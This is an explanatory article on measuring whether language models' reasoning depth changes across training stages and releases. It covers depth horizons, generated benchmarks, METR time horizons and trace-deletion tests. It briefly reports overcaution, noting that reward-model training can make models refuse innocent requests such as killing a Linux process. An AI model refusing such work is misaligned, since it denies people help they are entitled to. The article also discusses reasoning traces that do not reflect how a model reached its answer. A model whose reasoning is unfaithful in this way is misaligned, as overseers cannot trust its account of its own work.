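# Whether Reasoning Depth in Language Models Changes Across Training and Releases, and How to Measure It

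## What reasoning depth means and what the claims of decline say

Current large language models handle hard questions by first writing out their working, sometimes at great length. Reasoning depth is an informal name for how far a model can carry work in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Users and some researchers say that training models to be safer, more concise or cheaper to run has made them reason less deeply than earlier versions did. This "flattening claim" is hard to confirm or refute as it stands, because people use "depth" for at least four different quantities, and a single round of training can raise one while lowering another.

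### Why a model needs to write its steps down

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on training language models describes how the model generates text. Given the tokens so far, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model calculates the probabilities using billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and they stay fixed when the model is in use.

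That calculation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer gathers relevant information from elsewhere in the text and does arithmetic on it, and only the last layer produces a prediction. The designers fix the number of layers, so every token goes through the same number, whether it is easy or hard to predict. A layer does many operations in parallel, but the network cannot add layers when a problem requires more steps.

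This limit matters little for work that splits into independent parts, but it becomes a serious handicap when each step needs the result of the one before. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* describes a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, can solve only a restricted class of problems if it has to answer at once. Even solving linear equations is probably outside that class. The text a model writes on the way to its answer, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, loosens the limit because each token goes back in as input and the next run of the network can start from it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with T written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit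 of T logic gates can solve. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) computes upper bounds on the serial work that fits between two written tokens.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them, and the negative results rule out only solving every case perfectly. Experiments suggest the same conclusion, though. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models graphs with several equally long branches running out from a centre, named the node at the end of one branch, and asked which first step leads there. With its reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat chance on branches up to seven steps long. Models that the researchers trained to write out the path, working backwards from the target, solved branches of twenty steps, the longest tested, after only twenty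 training updates.

### From base model to product

Training first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. In Lambert's example, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continues a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. All later training is called post-training, and it usually has three ingredients.

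In supervised fine-tuning, which comes first, the model learns to imitate example answers until it replies to questions instead of continuing them. In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and the model is trained to give answers like the preferred ones. Often a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer will be preferred and then scores new answers. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a penalty keeps the trained model close to where it started. According to Lambert, relying too heavily on the reward model can make the trained model long-winded and flattering, and can make it refuse innocent requests such as how to kill a Linux process.

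The third ingredient, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. Lambert's example in *Lecture 5* is the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes its working and a final answer, and a program extracts the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the check takes almost no compute, always gives the same answer the same score and isn't affected by flattery, while a reward model has flaws that training can exploit. RLVR requires tasks with a checkable answer, which most open-ended requests don't have.

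The order of the stages varies between developers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every training stage of Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model. Imitation came first, then preference training, then RLVR. *Rufus-Air* (2026) puts preference training last, after imitation and six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, code, instruction-following and tool use. If preference training reduced reasoning depth, it could therefore undo gains that reinforcement learning had just produced in Rufus-Air, while in Olmo 3 Think the later reinforcement learning might reverse the loss.

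A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at some point during training. A release is one checkpoint that the developer offers to the public under a name, with particular settings. The settings that matter here are the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, and the harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory of earlier turns.

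### Four quantities that people call depth

Suppose x starts at 7 and is updated ten times. Each update halves x if it is even, or triples it and adds 5 if it is odd. The values are 26, 13, 44, 22, 11, 38, 19, 62, 31 and 98, so the answer is 98. The problem has a required depth of ten because, after the first update, choosing the rule for each one requires the result of the one before it.

Depth most naturally means the required depth a model can handle. Suppose the model gets each update right with probability p, given that it has been right so far. It then gets all N updates right with probability p^N. The depth horizon, the required depth at which success falls to 50%, is ln(0.5)/ln(p). A model with p = 0.95 solves the ten-update problem 60% of the time and has a horizon of about 13 or 14 updates. Raising p to 0.98 increases the success rate to 82% and the horizon to about 34 updates.

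*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured this on real models by keeping the content of a task fixed and varying only the number of steps, from 5 to 50. One of its tasks resembles the example above, but with seven variables to track instead of one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a per-step success rate of 0.987 on that task and still got 55% of the fifty-step problems right. On a task about alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each new link changes many others, the same model's per-step rate was 0.863, which gives a horizon of under five steps. A horizon therefore depends on both the model and the type of task, and a figure for "the model's depth" means little without a specified task. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests newer models on true-or-false logic problems and finds the same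 general pattern. Scores are near-perfect on shallow problems and then fall steeply, for most models after depth ten. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 through depth 12 but was close to chance by depth 22.

The length of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to its depth, though many chatbot users judge by it because length is what they see, when they see any reasoning at all. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that in several tasks the later part of the reasoning trace has little influence on the answer, and sometimes a harmful one. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the useful part ended around step five of six. Chapra and colleagues also tried forcing models to write out the full state of the problem at each step, but this did not change this limit.

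Some reasoning never appears in a model's output, because it happens in the layers while the network produces a single token. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested it with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. Claude Opus 4 got 31% of such two-step questions right, and the newer Opus 4.5 did worse. This is a decline between releases in one narrow sense of depth, and the test doesn't measure how well either model reasons when it can write out its steps. Greenblatt obtained the 31% by adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, and without this filler Opus 4 scored 17%. Extra tokens can evidently give a network room to compute even when they contain no reasoning.

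The last quantity is the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%.

Two versions of a model might handle the ten-update problem differently. The older one restates the question, explains each rule and double-checks itself, using 400 tokens with a per-step success rate of 0.95. The newer one just writes down ten numbers, using 50 tokens with a per-step success rate of 0.98. It writes seven-eighths less, but its depth horizon is more than twice as long. Someone who reads only the traces will report a collapse in reasoning, even though marking the answers would show a clear improvement.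 The range of solvable problems could change independently of both the amount of writing and the horizon. If another problem needs an unusual trick that the older version found once in a hundred tries and the newer version never finds, range has shrunk even though the horizon has grown.

### What a model can do and what it does by default

Ability is the best success rate a model can reach with the highest effort setting, plenty of room to write, and a clear instruction to work step by step. Default behaviour is how the model responds when the user leaves the settings alone, and developers change the defaults quite often. Testers can only establish a lower bound on ability, since a better prompt might always exist, but the distinction is clear enough in practice.

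According to Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of its developer documentation, Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, where earlier Opus models default to high. A program that leaves the setting out therefore runs one level lower after the upgrade. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* documents a larger change at OpenAI, where GPT-5.1 defaults to no reasoning and the models before it default to medium. Anyone who relied on the default would have lost reasoning when switching to GPT-5.1, and could have restored it by setting one parameter.

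Two models set to the same effort level can still do different amounts of thinking. Anthropic warns that this is true of Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5, and that effort is a signal to the model, not a strict budget. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* adds that the amount also varies by request, with little thinking on easy ones and more on hard ones. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that, inside a harness, effort also affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a long task before checking in with the user. Models can also differ in whether they keep earlier reasoning. By default, OpenAI carries reasoning from earlier turns into later ones for its GPT-5.6 models, which it did not do for the models before them.

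### Four testable versions of the flattening claim

*Preference or safety training lowers ability.* Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. A clean test compares the checkpoints just before and just after the preference stage, on problems whose content stays the same while the required depth rises. A lower depth horizon after the stage supports the claim if the drop persists when the prompt asks for written steps and both checkpoints write about the same amount. A steady or higher horizon counts against the claim, as does a drop that disappears once refusals and unusual answer formats are no longer marked as failed reasoning. The 2023 paper *LIMA*, which Lambert quotes, argues that a model gets nearly all its abilities from its base training and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use. If that were right, the claim would be false and users would mostly be noticing changes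 in style. Ettinger and colleagues report gains at every post-training stage of Olmo 3 Think, including preference training, which is some evidence against a tax. However, their benchmarks do not vary required depth, and a gain on shallow problems could hide a loss on deep ones.

*RLVR narrows the range of solvable problems.* This training may make a model reliable at what it could already do while erasing solutions it used to find only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a mechanism. Training typically samples a small group of attempts per problem. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, more than 90% of groups of eight contain no success, so there is nothing to reward on that problem, while training on easier problems keeps making the model's answers less varied. Evidence of narrowing would be a trained model that beats its base model at pass@1 but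 loses to it at pass@256, with the losses concentrated on problems the base model rarely solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a criterion for the opposite result, which is that the trained model solves problems the base model failed under the same large sampling budget. Neither pass@1 alone nor a depth horizon can show whether the range has narrowed or expanded.

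*Training for brevity cuts steps the model needs.* Developers do train models to give short answers. Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3 Instruct from the same base model as Olmo 3 Think, but it writes no separate reasoning trace and its preference data favoured concise replies. Shorter output alone is not evidence that needed steps were lost, since much of what a model writes may be padding. Evidence for the claim would be an interaction with required depth, in which accuracy holds on three-step problems but falls on fifteen-step ones as traces shrink. If accuracy stays level at every depth, the training cut only padding. If accuracy falls on the deeper problems, evaluators should repeat the test and explicitly ask for every step. A full recovery would mean that the training changed the model's default behaviour but not its ability.

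*Products come with less reasoning than they used to.* This could be true without any change in the weights, and it is probably the closest version to what most complaints about particular releases describe. Fewer reasoning tokens and lower success at the default settings would support it, especially if raising the effort restores the old performance. Equal or greater reasoning at the defaults would be evidence against it. If performance is still lower at the highest effort setting, that suggests the cause is the weights or the harness instead. Token counts alone are misleading here too, because a product can reason less than its predecessor and still answer better. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 at its lower effort settings often outperforms earlier models running at the second-highest setting.

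## Choosing test problems whose required depth can be set

Developers usually report one score per benchmark, which combines results from problems of many depths. Suppose a benchmark has 80 problems that need three dependent steps and 20 that need fifteen. An older version of a model, with a per-step success rate of 0.95, solves 86% of the short problems and 46% of the long ones, for a total of 78%. A newer version has a per-step rate of 0.98 but spoils 13% of its answers regardless of depth, for example by wrapping them in prose that the marking program can't read. It gets 82% of the short problems and 64% of the long ones, which also comes to 78%. The total is the same, although the newer version can reason through more than twice as many steps, on average, before making an error. Tidier answers can also hide a loss of depth.

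Sorting an existing benchmark's problems by depth is of limited help. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that testers can't adjust the difficulty of mathematics benchmarks, because it is fixed by the original problems. A competition problem that takes fifteen steps probably also requires rarer knowledge than one that takes three, so a model that fails it may lack either the knowledge or the ability to reason through that many steps. A cleaner test uses generated problems that share the same rules and wording and differ only in the number of steps.

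### How the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark works

Chapra and colleagues built their benchmark this way, with three families of tasks. In the grid task, the model applies a list of operations to a three-by-three grid of the digits 1 to 9, such as rotating the grid clockwise or shifting the middle row one place left. In the variable task, seven variables hold different digits, and each operation either moves the digits around or sets one variable to the last digit of the sum of two numbers. In the alliance task, each step adds an alliance or a rivalry between agents, and the model must then say how one agent regards another.

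Depth runs from 5 to 50 in steps of five. The researchers call each combination of model, task and depth a cell, and they generated 40 problems per cell from separate random seeds. Five models, three tasks and ten depths give 150 cells and 6,000 trials.

The program that generates a problem also carries out the operations, so it stores the correct state after every step as well as the final answer. The model is prompted to list the state it reaches after every step. A second program compares the two lists and records the first step at which they differ. For example, if the model mirrors the grid when it should have rotated it clockwise, the program records that step as the one where the reasoning went wrong.

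Each trial is classed as a correct answer, a wrong step, a broken task rule (such as giving two variables the same digit), output that the program can't parse, output that stops midway, or a network error. Only the first three count towards the per-step success rate, and the researchers treat the rest as missing data. This keeps formatting trouble out of the depth measure. But long outputs are the most likely to stop midway, so if many do, the remaining trials at large depths may be the easier ones. The marking seems sound. The researchers checked 150 awkward outputs by hand and found that the program had accepted no wrong answers and rejected about 2% of right ones.

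Checking every step also reveals right answers that a model reached by wrong steps. These made up 14.5% of all right answers, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the share was 8% on the variable task and 56% (14 of 25) on the alliance task. In the variable task, this can happen when a later operation overwrites a wrong digit before another operation uses it. Such overwriting also means that a list of fifty operations can have a required depth of less than fifty. Testers can prevent this by making every operation depend on the previous result, as in the earlier example of a number that the model repeatedly halves or triples.

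### From a per-step rate to a horizon

Let p₁ be the probability that the model gets the first step right, p₂ the probability that it gets the second right given that the first was right, and so on. The probability that all N steps are right is exactly p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N, however the steps influence one another. If the rate is the same p at every step, this reduces to the earlier formula,

P(correct at depth N) = p^N.

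Setting P to one half and taking logarithms gives the depth horizon,

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate, 1 − p, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate on the variable task was 0.987. Suppose further training lowered it to 0.980. Success at depth 5 would fall from 94% to 90%, a loss of about 3 points that most testers would attribute to chance. At depth 50 it would fall from 52% to 36%, a loss of 16 points, and the horizon would shrink from 53 steps to 34. The gap is widest at about 60 steps. It then narrows because both versions fail most longer problems, and at 150 steps it is only nine points. Problems near the two versions' horizons are therefore the most useful for detecting a change in p, and short ones are nearly useless.

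A chart of depth should also use the number of steps, not another measure of puzzle size. One of the nine adjustable puzzles that Utsho and colleagues use is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks between pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 88% of seven-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and under 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. When plotted against the number of disks, accuracy would therefore collapse abruptly even if the model followed the algorithm perfectly apart from a constant rate of slips. Utsho and colleagues instead interpret an abrupt collapse as a sign that models match patterns rather than follow an algorithm.

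### Where the formula fails

The formula fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results well on the variable task. It predicts scores of 88% at depth 10 and 52% at depth 50, and the model scored 90% and 55%. The formula fits poorly on the grid task, where the fitted rate is 0.929.

| Depth | Predicted (0.929^N) | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 57.5% |
| 10 | 48% | 25% |
| 20 | 23% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 11% | 10% |
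| 40 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 10% |

Chapra and colleagues report that the formula explains over 90% of the variance on these two tasks and that its errors have no pattern. For this model on the grid, the errors have an obvious pattern, with every result up to depth 20 below the prediction and every result from depth 35 onwards above it. The formula also overestimates the horizon. A rate of 0.929 implies 9.4 steps, but the observed success rate falls below 50% at about six. It is safer to read the horizon off the observed curve and use the formula as a summary only where it fits.

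Chapra and colleagues expect the formula to be too optimistic at large depths, because an error corrupts the text that later steps build on. But accuracy in the grid results at large depths is higher than the formula predicts. Their argument also has a gap, because the rate p already assumes that everything so far is right. A trial fails at its first error, and any later errors make no difference. Errors that cluster in the same trials leave more trials free of errors than the same number scattered evenly. The formula would be too optimistic if p fell as a problem went on, perhaps because the model loses track in a long text.

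Lucky answers are one possible reason for the surplus at large depths. Fifteen of Claude's 73 correct answers on the grid followed a wrong step, and if most of those were on long problems, they would account for the whole surplus.

Uneven difficulty would have the same effect. Suppose the per-step success rate is 0.985 on a fifth of the problems and 0.84 on the rest. Overall success would be 52% at depth 5, 31% at depth 10 and 9% at depth 50. This is much like the observed curve, because only the easy problems are still solvable at large depths. With random grid operations, such differences should mostly average out over fifty steps, so luck seems the more likely explanation here. Uneven difficulty is a bigger concern in handwritten tests.

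On the variable task, DeepSeek's chat model solved 37.5% of five-step problems and 52.5% of twenty-step ones, where the formula predicts 79% and 40%. A model that fails most of the shortest problems is probably failing for some reason other than depth. Writing the success rate as c × p^N allows for this, where c is the share of problems without such failures. Dividing the success rate at one depth by the rate at a smaller depth cancels c and leaves p raised to the difference between the depths. In the example at the start of this section, the newer version got 64% at fifteen steps and 82% at three. The ratio is 0.78, and its twelfth root is the true per-step rate of 0.98.

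The alliance task starts at depth 5, which is too deep. Claude, the best model on it, got only 35% at that depth, so its horizon of 4.7 steps is an extrapolation to depths that the researchers never tested. The depth-5 result alone would suggest a horizon nearer three steps. Testing problems of one to four steps would show where the horizon is.

### Newer models on logic programs

The five models in the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark date from 2024 or early 2025, and none is a specialised reasoning model, so its figures can't be applied to current products. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, from October 2026, covers eight newer models. A Prolog program consists of facts and if-then rules. For example, a rule might state that p(X, Y) is true if q(Y, X) and s(X) are both true. The model has to decide whether a given statement follows from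 the program. Each symbol has only one rule, so the model never has to abandon one rule and try another, and the symbols have no meaning, so general knowledge doesn't help.

For each even depth from 0 to 22, the researchers generated 100 provable and 100 unprovable statements and confirmed the answers with an ordinary Prolog interpreter, which took only half a second on the largest programs. With effort set to high, GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16, but its accuracy fell to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16.

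Guessing scores 50% on average on such a test. A model that works out a share q of the problems and guesses the rest scores (1 + q)/2, so GPT-5.5's 67% corresponds to working out about 34% of them. The depth horizon is the depth at which the score crosses 75% rather than 50%, because 75% corresponds to working out half the problems.

In practice, most of the models answered "unprovable" more often as depth rose, rather than guessing evenly. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements and rightly rejected 91 of the unprovable ones. It would have scored 91% on a test made up only of unprovable statements, even though it had essentially stopped reasoning, since its traces named the missing fact in only 11% of those 91 correct rejections. GPT-5.5 did better, but its reasoning summaries named the missing fact in only 34 of 84 correct rejections.

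Depth is also tangled up with length. Every rule and fact in a program is needed for the proof, so the median program grows from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22. A model might fail the deep problems simply because it gets lost in long texts. To separate the two, the researchers wrote 50 programs of equal depth and asked about statements at different points along each proof, so that a shallow question came with as much text as a deep one. They ran this on four open models:

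| Depth | Text grows with depth | About 2,600 tokens at every depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 86% |
| 4 | 98% | 77% |
| 10 | 70% | 68% |

Lengthening the text lowered scores by about 14 points even on questions that needed no reasoning. Scores fell another 17 points when depth increased and the amount of text stayed the same. Testers who don't control for length could easily mistake a version that handles long inputs badly for one that reasons less deeply. A problem generator can easily add this control by padding shallow problems with irrelevant rules or operations until they are as long as the deep ones.

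### Grading tasks by human working time

Real work rarely comes with a step count. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals attempt self-contained tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model equipped with tools then attempts each task six times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve for the probability of success P on a task that takes a person time t as

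ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t),

with α and β fitted separately for each model. The 50% time horizon is the t at which P is one half, which works out as 2^(α/β). It measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model runs.

Human time resembles required depth in that METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which many people could do in parallel, as a thousand-hour task. But a task can also take a person a long time because it involves a lot of typing or looking things up, neither of which is a dependent step.

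Time horizons have grown fast. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The most recent figure is third-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Even if that is somewhat off, a general decline in performance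 on this kind of work from release to release looks very unlikely.

The time horizon is poorly suited to comparing two neighbouring versions. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its lower end almost touched the estimate for Opus 4.5. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take humans eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of those and estimated the rest. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR also chooses a suitable harness for each model, which is sensible for measuring ability, but a difference between two horizons may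 then come from the harness rather than the weights.

Equal ratios of human time also don't represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data with a flexible curve linking human time to difficulty for AI. They found the curve nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A drop from 15 minutes to 4 might therefore reflect very little loss of ability, even though it would look alarming.

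METR's tasks also vary widely in difficulty. Among those that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its 50% success rate therefore depends mostly on which tasks METR happened to include, and a per-step success rate calculated from it would be meaningless.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizons are far too long for real work. He finds that the 80%-success horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports from internal use and 41 times as long as those Google reports. He projected these horizons from a general capability index instead of using METR's direct measurements, so the projection may explain some of the gap. But METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and in its November update it judged that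 none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful. The time horizon is best read as a measure of performance on long, checkable technical work.

### Saturated tests and memorised problems

A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Cotra described METR's suite as nearly saturated in March 2026 and blamed this for the wide interval around the estimate for Opus 4.6. Writing more week-long tasks is expensive, but a generator can produce deeper problems simply by increasing N. Two models with per-step success rates of 0.99 and 0.999 would solve 95% and 99.5% of problems at depth 5, a difference few tests could detect, but 37% and 90% at depth 100.

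Problems that are far too deep also waste effort. On the alliance task, no model scored above 8% at any depth beyond five. To avoid both mistakes, testers can run a small pilot, doubling the depth from one step until the stronger version fails most problems, and then spread the main test over the depths where the success rate falls. The main test should also include some one-step problems, to show how many problems each version gets wrong for reasons unrelated to depth.

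Memorised answers are harder to spot. Public benchmarks find their way into training data, and Utsho and colleagues warn that repeated exposure across model generations can look like progress in reasoning. In tests of the flattening claim, memorisation usually favours the newer version, which has had more chances to see an old benchmark, and this can hide a decline. Memorisation also distorts the curve. Recalling an answer is no harder at fifty steps than at five, so memorisation raises scores most where the model would otherwise succeed least, which makes the measured horizon too long.

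The Prolog researchers published their generator along with their 2,400 problems and the models' responses. Models may have memorised the published answers, so anyone repeating the test should generate new problems with new random seeds. Testing the same model version on both sets is also useful, because a higher score on the published problems at equal depth suggests memorisation. This check is weak at depths 0 and 2, where the programs can take only a few shapes and new problems will closely resemble the old ones.

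Even when test problems are newly generated, a developer could have trained the model on thousands of others from the same public generator. The model would then get better at that kind of problem without necessarily reasoning more deeply on other kinds. Utsho and colleagues found that gains on one family of puzzles did not carry over to others. Testers should therefore include at least one unpublished family of problems and be wary of any change in the horizon that appears in only one family.

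## Measuring depth from reasoning traces and from inside the network

The tests described so far are based on a model's answers and on whether each written step is correct. Other measures are based on how the model reaches an answer. Some involve editing the reasoning trace and recording what happens to the answer, and others involve reading the activity of the network's layers. These measures could in principle show that a new version reasons less deeply even though its scores have not dropped. But on most of them, a difference between two versions is hard to interpret, and some can fall when a model improves.

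### Deleting steps from a reasoning trace

If a model needs a step to reach its answer, removing that step should spoil the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-for-Accuracy*, turn this idea into a measure called Effective Logical Depth (ELD). The tester deletes step t from a trace and asks for the answer again. Over many problems, f(t) is the share of cases in which the deletion turns a right answer into a wrong one. For a trace of T steps,

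ELD = c × (f(1) + f(2) + … + f(T)),

where c only sets the scale. With c = 1, a twelve-step trace with four essential steps and eight steps of padding has an ELD of 4.

In the researchers' main task, a model adds up a list of n whole numbers between −9 and 9, writing down each running total. This method takes n steps, although adding the numbers in pairs would take only five rounds for a list of 32. The written steps clearly help the model reach the right answer on this task. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to answer at once, it got 34% of four-number sums right and 1% of 32-number sums. When it wrote out every total, it got 58% of the 32-number sums right. When the researchers gave it the first four totals of a correct sixteen-step trace and allowed no further steps, its accuracy was about 1%.

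For the deletion test, the researchers took traces that had led to right answers. Multiplying the average failure rate by the number of steps gives the approximate ELD, with c = 1:

| Numbers in the sum | Llama 3.1 8B: failures after deletion | ELD | Qwen2.5 7B: failures after deletion | ELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.9% | 0.3 | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| 8 | 16.5% | 1.3 | 1.8% | 0.1 |
| 16 | 16.9% | 2.7 | 11.3% | 1.8 |
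| 32 | 22.5% | 7.2 | 28.4% | 9.1 |

Both models wrote the same eight running totals for the eight-number sums, but Llama's ELD was about nine times Qwen's because Qwen was better at continuing from a damaged trace. A drop in ELD between versions could therefore mean that the newer one recovers better from missing steps.

The experiment also departs from the definition. The researchers hid step t and everything after it, then let the model continue from the last visible total with the full list of numbers in view. This mostly tests whether the model can redo the rest of the sum. They report that in long sums the model fails most often when early steps are hidden, but hiding an early step also leaves the most additions to redo. That is enough to explain most of the pattern. A model that got 2% of additions wrong would fail 46% of the time when the cut came early in a 32-number sum, 32% in the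 middle and 10% near the end. Llama failed 53%, 21% and 12% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then deleted the first three steps of each solution in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with solutions written by people. When the model saw only the remaining text, without the question, it still gave the right answer at least 97.6% of the time. When it also saw the question and had to solve the problem, accuracy fell to between 77% and 80%, depending on the style of the solution. The first figure is high partly because the researchers dropped cases where the model's answer did not appear in the remaining text. Even so, how much damage the same deletion appears to do can depend on the instructions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their depth budget isn't calibrated across models.

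Writing style also affects ELD. In the earlier example of a number updated ten times, the older version of the model double-checked itself, while the newer one wrote only ten numbers. Deleting a line from the older version's trace does little harm if the double-check repeats the value, but deleting one of the newer version's numbers is more likely to cause an error. The newer version would therefore get the higher ELD, although both versions carry out the same ten dependent steps.

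### Traces that do not show how the model found its answer

A reasoning trace can be correct and still contribute nothing to the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives an example in which DS-R1-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, had to find the fastest of five runners. After the first written step, the model's commitment to its final answer was already 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then worked out the speeds correctly over ten more steps, and its commitment never moved by more than 0.03. Deleting any of those ten steps would probably have changed nothing, so they would add almost nothing to ELD. That would be accurate for the written steps, but it would not show how much work the network had done inside its layers before writing them. On another problem, Qwen2.5 14B's commitment jumped from 0 to 1 between the second and third steps, so the decisive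 reasoning was apparently never written down.

Steps that barely affect the answer are common. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores each step by its causal effect on the answer and treats those scoring below 0.005 as possibly decorative. About 35% of the steps in Kimi K2.6's traces scored below this threshold, and smaller models generally had more such steps. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its own work, so counting self-corrections is a poor measure of how carefully a model reasoned.

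*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) scores each reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of a correct final answer. When a model without a thinking mode answered wrongly, the decisive step was most often the one that stated the final answer. This suggests that the error often came at the very end, after steps that may have been sound.

Another approach is to find the point where the answer stops changing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts a trace after each sentence, asks the model for its answer, and finds where that answer settles on the final one, after which the rest of the trace is surplus. It sensibly leaves out problems that the model already answers correctly with no trace, since a trace can't be necessary there. But those problems may differ between two versions of a model. A stronger version that solves more problems without a trace will seem to write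 more decorative steps. A fair comparison should use only problems that neither version can solve without a trace, and raising the required depth is the easiest way to get them.

Cutting a trace short doesn't always stop the reasoning. Testers often do this by inserting the marker that ends a model's thinking and starts its answer, but Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that the model may keep reasoning in the answer itself. The deleted steps then look unnecessary even though the model has redone them. Limiting the answer to a few tokens mostly prevents this.

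### The deep-thinking ratio

The intermediate layers of a network hold provisional predictions of the next token. Researchers can read these with the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer. The prediction of a word like "and" often settles early, while the number after an equals sign may keep changing until the last few layers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines the deep-thinking ratio (DTR) as the share of a model's tokens whose predictions settle only in the late layers.

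Suppose the network has L layers, and let p(t, l) be the prediction for token t at layer l. The researchers compare it with the final layer's prediction using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they differ:

D(t, l) = JSD(p(t, L), p(t, l)).

The settling layer c(t) is the first layer at which D(t, l) is no larger than a threshold g. A token counts as deep-thinking if c(t) is at least ρL, rounded up, and

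DTR = (number of deep-thinking tokens) / (total number of tokens).

Chen and colleagues set g to 0.5 and ρ to 0.85. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with 36 layers, a token therefore counts if its prediction first comes close to the final one at layer 31 or later. A prediction that comes close at layer 10, moves away and returns at layer 33 counts as settled at layer 10, which fits badly with the stated aim of detecting sustained revision. The formula implies that lowering ρ can only raise the ratio, but the paper's discussion describes the opposite, and the formula is the better guide for anyone changing the thresholds.

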